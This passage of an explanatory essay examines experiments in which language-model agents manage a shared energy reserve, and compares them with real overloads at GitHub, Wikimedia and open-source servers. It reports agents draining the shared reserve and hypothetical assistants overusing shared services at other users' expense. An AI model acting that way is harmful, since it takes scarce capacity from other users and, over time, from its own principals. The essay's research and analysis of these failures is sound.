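Each household uses its own battery before it draws on the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, each household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

If every household stores its whole surplus, each is still 2.75 kWh short each night, and the group is 11 kWh short. Contributions do not reduce this shortage, because a household that contributes 1 kWh needs 1 kWh more at night, and 5% of the contribution is lost on the way into the reserve. To take less from the reserve, households have to switch something off or buy from the grid.

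The prompt instructs each agent to maintain its own supply throughout the run while limiting its grid purchases and the demand it switches off. It includes a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve.

### Logistic regrowth and the maximum sustainable yield

The reserve regrows by the same formula as the lake in Gupta and colleagues' study, known as the logistic rule. If S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r the regrowth rate, the reserve gains

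rS(1 − S/K)

each day. A nearly empty reserve gains little because there is little to grow from, and a nearly full one gains little because there is little room left. With a capacity of 60 kWh and a regrowth rate of 0.611, the daily gains are:

| Energy in the reserve | Daily gain |
|---|---|
| 6 kWh | 3.3 kWh |
| 15 kWh | 6.9 kWh |
| 30 kWh | 9.2 kWh |
| 45 kWh | 6.9 kWh |
| 60 kWh | 0 kWh |

The gain peaks at rK/4, here 9.17 kWh. Fisheries scientists call this peak the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every round indefinitely. Taking that much leaves no margin for error. If the reserve falls to 25 kWh, it gains only 8.9 kWh a day, so a group that keeps taking 9.17 kWh will eventually empty it.

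Every run starts with 30 kWh in the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the regrowth rate, which set the reserve's peak regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The households' combined nightly shortage of 11 kWh is 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of that peak.

Even in the scarcest condition, the group has to save only 1.83 kWh a night while the reserve is at full health. That is about 0.46 kWh per household, or 15% of each household's flexible demand. Use slowly reduces the reserve's capacity, so each household's cut would eventually have to rise to just over 0.5 kWh.

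### Where depletion began

The main measure is the reserve gap. For each round, the researchers calculate how far the reserve ends the night below half of its current capacity, as a share of that half. They then average over all rounds, counting rounds at or above half as zero. A reserve that always held 15 of 60 kWh would have a gap of 0.5. This table gives the averages over ten runs per condition, with the group's shortage as a percentage of peak renewal:

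| Model | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% | 120%, fast renewal | 120%, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

The change between 100% and 110% is very unlikely to be due to chance, because, for each model, every run at 110% had a larger gap than every run at 100%.

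The reserve ran down gradually, whereas Curvo and colleagues found that failing groups in the fishery typically took more than 70% of the fish in their first harvest. In the scarcest energy condition, the average reserve fell below half of its capacity between rounds 5 and 7 and became effectively empty between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model. The agents emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs at the normal, low reasoning effort. An empty reserve has nothing to regrow from, and the agents never contributed enough to restore it.

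In the fast-renewal check, the researchers raised the regrowth rate to 0.90 and the group's shortage to 16.2 kWh, again 120% of peak renewal. The gaps grew for all three models, so slow regrowth did not cause the depletion. More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The small changes for GPT and Grok could be due to chance.

The agents' requests can make overuse look worse than it was. In the first twelve rounds of the scarcest condition, Gemini's agents requested 1.48 times the peak renewal, or about 13.6 kWh a night, although the group was only 11 kWh short. They probably contributed part of their surplus by day and requested it back at night. The reserve's capacity wore down faster under Gemini than under the other models at 100%, which would happen if more energy passed through it.

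### What an empty reserve took from the households

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve later had to do without it. Judging by grid purchases, the damage looks modest. In the scarcest condition, GPT groups bought an average of 16.8 kWh, Gemini groups 39.7 and Grok groups 28.4, nearly all of it in the second half of the run.

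Those purchases are only part of what the households lost. When the reserve is empty, the group is short 11 kWh every night, but agents can keep most of this out of the grid figures by switching off flexible demand. The paper gives no totals for switched-off demand, but the rules allow a rough estimate for Grok. Its reserve was empty for about ten rounds, so its households went without roughly 110 kWh from the reserve. They bought 28 kWh of this and presumably switched off most of the rest. Keeping the reserve half full for the whole run would have required cuts of only about 40 kWh, so "self-defeating" is accurate for Grok, at least, even within 24 rounds.

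### A planner and four self-interested households

To find out whether depletion was avoidable, the researchers computed two benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to minimise the group's losses. In the second, each household minimises only its own losses, given what the others do. Both count a loss of 1 point for each kWh bought from the grid and half a point for each kWh switched off. They weight later losses by a discount factor γ, which the agents never see.

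A simplified calculation for the scarcest condition shows why the two can differ. If every household switches off 0.46 kWh a night, each loses 0.23 points a round. If nobody does, the reserve runs out in round 14, and from then on each household loses at least 1.38 points a round. At γ = 0.90, losses that begin 13 rounds from now count for about a quarter of their value, or 0.35 points. This is more than the 0.23 points lost by switching off, so the planner makes the cuts.

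Suppose three households make their cuts and the fourth considers stopping. Without the fourth household's cuts, the reserve still lasts about 30 rounds. At γ = 0.90, losses that far away count for only 4% of their value, or 0.06 points, so a selfish household stops cutting. If all four follow the same reasoning, the reserve runs out in round 14 and they are all worse off. At γ = 0.95, the same loss counts for 0.30 points and the household keeps cutting.

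The full benchmark calculations agree. These are the reserve gaps for self-interested households:

| Condition | γ = 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| 120% | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 120%, fast renewal | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner's gap is zero in every condition at γ = 0.95. In the two main scarcity conditions, GPT's results fall between the self-interested results for γ = 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's close to those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. They add that the comparison does not measure a discount factor inside the models, and that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or failed coordination could produce the same pattern.

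Both benchmarks consider only constant policies, in which a household requests the same fraction of its need whether the reserve holds 50 kWh or 5. The planner result still holds, since a single policy that preserves the reserve is enough to prove that depletion was avoidable. But the restriction weakens the claim that self-interested households would preserve the reserve at γ = 0.95. If the others draw more whenever the reserve is fuller, a household has less reason to save energy that they will take. Households could also cut back only when the reserve is low, however, which might make the reserve easier to preserve.

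### A rule that ignores the future

A fixed habit would explain Grok's results more simply than impatience would. Each household would store its whole surplus, switch nothing off and request the rest of the energy it needs from the reserve every night, whatever the reserve's level. The middle column shows the gaps this habit would produce under the published rules, including wear. The fast-renewal figure assumes that the batteries start with the same charge as in the main conditions.

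| Condition | Grok-4.3 | Requesting the full shortage every night | Self-interested households, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 110% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 120% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 120%, fast renewal | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

In the main conditions, the habit and the impatient benchmark give the same gaps, so those conditions cannot distinguish them. They differ in the fast-renewal check, where households with γ = 0.90 would have preserved much more of the reserve than Grok's agents did, while the fixed habit predicts Grok's result almost exactly. The habit also matches Grok's early requests, which averaged 1.11 times peak renewal.

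An agent with this habit does not weigh the present against the future. The habit would also explain why the reserve survived at 80% and 100%, where requesting the full shortage does little harm within 24 rounds. At 100%, wear would have pushed the reserve below half its capacity within a few more rounds. Survival in these easier conditions is therefore weak evidence that Grok's agents were managing the reserve.

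GPT's agents held back a little, with early requests about 6% below the full shortage, roughly a third of the saving they needed. Gemini's agents improved with more reasoning, which also shows that they could depart from a fixed habit.

The prompt may encourage the habit, because it lists switched-off demand among the things to limit. To preserve the reserve, an agent has to accept a small amount of switched-off demand every night to avoid larger amounts later.

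### What the agents could not see

The program showed each agent the current reserve and its expected gain for the day, but no earlier values, so an agent could not see that the reserve had been falling for ten rounds. To notice the overuse, it had to assume that the other households had the same needs, multiply its own shortage by four, and compare the result with the expected gain. The first round was misleading too. The batteries started with 2.5 kWh, so each household was only 0.25 kWh short on the first night, and the reserve looked more than sufficient.

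The prompt also describes regrowth inaccurately. The reserve is described as gaining more when it "has room" and nothing when it is full, which is true only above half capacity. An agent that believed this would expect a nearly empty reserve to recover fastest, when it actually recovers slowest. Without past values, the agent could not discover the mistake.

Other experiments suggest that the lack of history could matter. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play a public goods game in groups of three, with a 99% chance of another round each time. Six of the models contributed in 0% to 11% of their decisions without any history, and in 44% to nearly 100% when they could see the last two rounds. But longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. History in the public goods game lets agents respond to one another's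 choices, whereas in the reserve even a record of past energy levels would help, because it would show the decline.

### An unknown end date

The agents did not know that the run would last 24 rounds. A household that expected it to end within about a dozen rounds would have been right to drain the reserve. In the benchmark, a discount factor of 0.90 can describe either a household that cares less about later rounds or one that cares about every round equally but expects a 10% chance that each will be the last.

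Models can change how much they take depending on what a prompt says about the future. In *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), models from seven open-weight families made single decisions in a common-pool game. They chose the restrained option 43.9% of the time when told the round was the last, and 59.0% when told there was a 99% chance of another. The second prompt also told them to maximise long-run points, so the chance of another round may not explain the whole difference. In a public goods game, the same change of prompt had almost no effect.

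Models can react in opposite ways to the chance that a game will end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on tournaments in which the chance of the game ending after each round ranged from 10% to 75%. At 75%, Gemini always defected and OpenAI's model always cooperated. Telling agents how long the energy run will last, or the chance of another round, would show how much of the depletion comes from their assumptions about when it will end.

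### Small models and lone managers

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small models, so larger ones might do better. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, GPT-4o-mini's groups collapsed while GPT-4o's lasted the full year. But size is unlikely to explain everything, because GPT-5-mini, also a small model, sustained Kulshreshtha and colleagues' fishery in every run without a saboteur. Its agents could talk, though, and their lake had a simpler growth rule than the energy reserve. Asking the energy agents separate questions about the next day's reserve, similar to Piatti and colleagues' foresight tests for the fishery, would show whether they understood the harder rule.

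It is also uncertain whether sharing the reserve caused the problem. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* describes an experiment in which 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, each had exclusive control of a simulated fish stock. They still built 60% too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level, probably because they misjudged how it would respond to their decisions.

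Language models can make similar mistakes alone. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave single agents a renewable resource to harvest for 100 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test one agent controlling all four households. If that agent also emptied the reserve, poor coordination between households could not be the main problem.

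Impatience is easier to measure outside the game. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends measuring it with choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, because these separate a preference for the present from poor planning or inattention. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used such choices and found that most models' answers did not fit orderly discounting, in which a larger reward makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so. A single discount factor would poorly describe how those models weigh the future, even if it reproduced how fast they drained a reserve.

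## What the games predict about deployed agents

Companies now run agents that write code, search the web and make bookings for many different users. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the failure in their energy reserve could recur wherever such agents share something that persists, such as computing capacity or an online service that can handle only so many requests. That forecast depends on four premises:

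1. Deployed agents share a resource that they can exhaust.
2. No binding rule limits how much each agent takes.
3. Their instructions favour their own user over everyone else's.
4. Models behave in real tasks as they do in the games.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat the depletion of shared resources as a form of conflict between agents with partly different aims. Their near-term example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. They also expect companies to deploy agents that use or manage web services, communication networks, roads and natural resources. They warn that without some way to govern those agents, the resources could run out quickly or become available only to a few powerful actors.

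Their experimental evidence comes mainly from GovSim, and they interpret it loosely. The 54% survival rate was the best model's, but they take it to mean that agents ruined the resource in nearly half of all cases. Across all the models tested, only about one run in ten lasted the full year. Most failed groups collapsed within two months, which left little time for the cascade they describe, in which agents respond to overuse by taking more.

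### A rate-limited service

Willis and colleagues give a more concrete example in which many assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same API (an interface through which programs use a service). The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. They act too fast for users to approve each request, so users control them mainly through instructions given beforehand.

Some invented numbers show the incentives. Suppose 100 assistants share a service that can complete 1,000 requests a minute, and each assistant always has more work to send. When requests exceed capacity, the service completes a random selection and refuses the rest, but refusing a request takes a fifth as much work as completing one. If the assistants send L requests and the service completes S of them, then S + 0.2(L − S) = 1,000, which gives

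S = 1,250 − 0.25L

| Requests from each assistant | Total sent | Total completed | Completed per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 750 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

If one assistant sends 20 requests while the others send 10 each, it gets nearly 20 completed, and each of the others loses about 0.12 of a completed request. With n assistants, the Nash equilibrium is a total of 5,000(n − 1)/n requests. For 100 assistants that is 4,950, of which the service completes 12 or 13. As in Gordon's open fishery, almost the whole surplus is lost.

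Unlike the fish in GovSim's lake, the service's capacity returns in full every minute, however much of it agents used in the minute before. A selfish agent with good foresight has a reason to leave fish in the lake for later, but it has no future capacity to protect in the service. An agent that calculates better therefore sends more requests. Results from the fishery are of little help in predicting how agents will use services of this kind. The laboratory pool that Ostrom, Gardner and Walker used is a closer match.

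Automatic retries make the service more like the lake. Suppose every refused request is retried a minute later, and new requests rise from 1,000 to 1,100 for one minute. The service refuses 125 requests in that minute. The backlog then grows by a quarter every minute, because refusals use up capacity, and 17 minutes after the peak the service completes no requests.

A similar problem worsened a real outage at GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and began when a critical component failed to scale with a new peak in traffic. Errors in some services then set off a retry loop that increased traffic during the recovery, and engineers had to control the loop before they could safely restore service. GitHub responded by limiting retries between its services.

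### Quotas, prices and queues

The owner of the service can change the agents' incentives without changing the agents. Suppose the service accepts at most 10 requests a minute from each assistant and can turn away the rest using almost none of its capacity. An assistant that sends 50 requests a minute gets no more of them accepted than one that sends 10, so even a selfish assistant has no reason to send extra. But a fixed quota wastes capacity when some assistants are idle. It also fails if a user can open five free accounts and collect five quotas.

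A price instead allocates requests by how much users will pay for them. Suppose 100 assistants share a service that can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and each can use up to 20. A completed request is worth 3 cents to half of the users and 1 cent to the other half. At 2 cents a request, only the first half buy, and their requests fill the service. The completed work is worth $30 a minute, compared with $20 under equal quotas. But prices favour users who can pay, which is part of what Hammond and colleagues fear.

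A simple queue still gives assistants an incentive to send too many requests, because each request holds a place in it. If the service instead takes one request from each assistant in turn, an assistant gains nothing by sending extra requests, though the service still has to tell users apart. Taking turns also wastes less capacity than a fixed quota, because when half of the assistants are idle, the others can have 20 requests each.

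In April 2026, GitHub reported that long sessions with several agents working in parallel were using far more computing capacity than subscriptions to Copilot, its AI coding assistant, could support. A handful of requests could cost GitHub more than a customer's monthly fee. Because the fee was flat, customers had little financial reason to limit their use until they reached a cap.

GitHub paused new sign-ups for several plans, tightened its per-session and weekly usage limits, and advised customers near their limits to run fewer tasks in parallel. Customers on a more expensive plan got more than five times the basic allowance. By June, GitHub (2026) offered budgets that cap each user's total consumption, but sign-ups remained closed. This case supports the premise that agents' users compete for a scarce resource, and shows how quickly an owner with accounts and billing can ration it.

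### Crawlers on the open web

Limits are harder to enforce on sites that anyone can read without an account. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the increase came from programs that collect images for AI models.

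Copying an article leaves it intact for the next reader, so the scarce resource is server capacity. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in regional data centres, where delivering them takes fewer resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, while crawlers also request obscure ones, which have to come from the core data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic.

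The steady load from crawlers leaves less room for sudden peaks. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and some of its connections were full for about an hour. People caused the peak, but crawlers had already used up part of the spare capacity.

Wikimedia first relied partly on guidance. In April 2025, its revised policy asked bot operators to download media files over no more than two connections at once, at up to 25 megabits per second. In March 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announced that the foundation would limit requests across all its APIs. According to a discussion on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, tools on the foundation's own cloud are exempt, users who identify themselves get generous limits, and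 heavy users can use a paid service. One participant worried that volunteers might give up on useful tasks if they first had to negotiate for access.

HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, objected to the foundation's account. Considerate users could download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which strains the servers less, but there had been no public bulk download of the media files for over a decade. Mueller replied that crawlers also collected material available in bulk, and that companies probably preferred one tool that worked on every website. A less harmful method therefore helps only if crawler operators have a reason to use it.

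Small sites have fewer options. In April 2026, requests to the server hosting the main Haskell compiler's code more than doubled within a week. A maintainer wrote on ghc-devs (2026), the project's mailing list, that rate limits had hardly helped because the requests came from so many places. The maintainer assumed AI crawlers were responsible but had no proof. In August, Simon Peyton Jones, one of Haskell's designers, suggested on ghc-devs that only logged-in users should have full access, with a read-only copy for everyone else. In *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes giving up a self-hosted code server and relying on GitHub and GitLab rather than fighting scrapers in spare time. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports similar trouble at many other open-source projects.

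*Mining the commons* points to a slower kind of damage. Scrapers draw readers away from Wikipedia, but readers' small donations pay for the servers that the scrapers use. If fewer readers visit, fewer may donate or become editors. This pool of donors and editors would resemble a fish stock more closely than server capacity does, because scraping today would reduce what is available later.

These cases show that users can overload a shared resource when nobody can enforce an allocation. They do not show how language-model agents choose, because a crawler can be an ordinary program that follows links at a speed set by the people who run it.

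### Agents and people using AI

GitHub's figures are more informative about agents. GitHub (2026) says software development with agents is the main reason its load has grown rapidly since December 2025. It began expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025, but by February it was designing for thirty times its current scale. Developers recorded 1.4 billion code changes in the busiest month up to April, and the monthly figure had reached 2.9 billion by August.

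*AI load breaks GitHub*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, puts more of the blame on GitHub. Its data show the load rising about 3.5 times in two years, while several other companies with heavy AI traffic stayed more reliable. GitHub also attributes some incidents to other causes. A software fault undid some merged code on 23 April, and an overload four days later probably came from a botnet attack. Even the failures caused by heavy traffic differ from the games, because GitHub could add capacity, whereas the fishers in GovSim could not enlarge their lake. The traffic figures also do not show whether an agent would have used less if it had known that others were waiting.

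People who use AI can cause the same problem without any autonomous agent. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, capped submissions for its 2027 edition at five per author. Researchers decide how many papers to send, and the cap limits how much of reviewers' scarce time any one author can take up, whether or not the author used AI. Bug reports can burden volunteer maintainers in the same way, since each takes time to check even if a program wrote it in seconds. If people decide what to submit, experiments on how models choose would be a poor guide to either problem.

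### Whose interests the instructions serve

Agents can overuse a service without being told to act selfishly. A coding agent told to finish a task quickly may send many parallel requests without considering other users. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

The premise is weaker when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can give them a common goal and budget, and it bears the loss if they waste that budget. Hammond and colleagues call failures among agents with the same goal miscoordination. They expect these failures to decrease as models become more capable, but conflict between agents with different goals may get worse. Many of the games in earlier sections paid each agent for its own result, so they are more relevant to assistants working for different customers than to a team of agents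 inside one company.

### From a game to a working team

The least certain premise is that behaviour in games carries over to real work. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, an overview of the field, notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models prompted with a script, without tools or added reasoning methods. The script usually describes the shared resource and the other players. A deployed agent may see only an error message, so a model that shows restraint in a game about a shared lake may not recognise a slow API as the same problem.

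*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* directly tests whether models' behaviour in games predicts how well they work in teams. The researchers had 41 open-weight models play six games, then used the same models in simulated research projects. In each project, four teams of two or three agents analysed data with Python and other tools, passed files to one another and wrote a report. The four teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and if it ran out, a report could be left unfinished.

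Across 17,388 project runs, another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how those scores differed for a model one standard deviation higher on a game measure, after adjusting for the other games, general ability and the project's conditions:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort limits everyone | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
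| Larger withdrawals from a pool that funds joint production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken from a common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to the group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The association between the common-pool game and completeness could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, models that coordinate well and invest in team production produce better reports on all three measures, but only the results of the joint-production game fit that claim. Models that contributed more to the public good produced less accurate and less complete reports, which is hard to reconcile with a general disposition to cooperate.

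The large, opposite quality results for the two common-pool games probably mean that the statistical model could not separate two similar measures. A language model one standard deviation higher on both would score only 0.13 higher for quality. The published formula also has no term for other differences between language models, so it treats about 85 project conditions per model as independent evidence. With only 41 models to compare, the results are less certain than they appear. The researchers claim an association rather than a cause.

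The projects also lack the conflict between individual and group interests that is central to most of the games. All the agents worked towards the same report, so an agent that wasted credits damaged its own team's result. The study therefore tests thrift and coordination more than free-riding.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues still have a good reason to study groups, because reading one agent's output can miss a failure that arises only from many agents together. In the rate-limited service, doubling one assistant's requests lowers everyone else's completed work by only about 1%, and that assistant's log would look like that of a busy but harmless program. A quota should solve the problem for Copilot whatever the log looks like, because every user has an account, but rate limits failed on the Haskell server.

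Willis and colleagues describe their simulations of users copying one another as structural rather than predictive. The simulations can show designers which habits would spread if nothing restrained them, but not how soon. To forecast what deployed agents will do, researchers could have tool-using agents perform long tasks for separate customers on one rate-limited service, without telling them they are in a game. Running the same tasks with no limit, with quotas per account and with a price per request would show how much the outcome depends on the model once the service's owner has set a limit.
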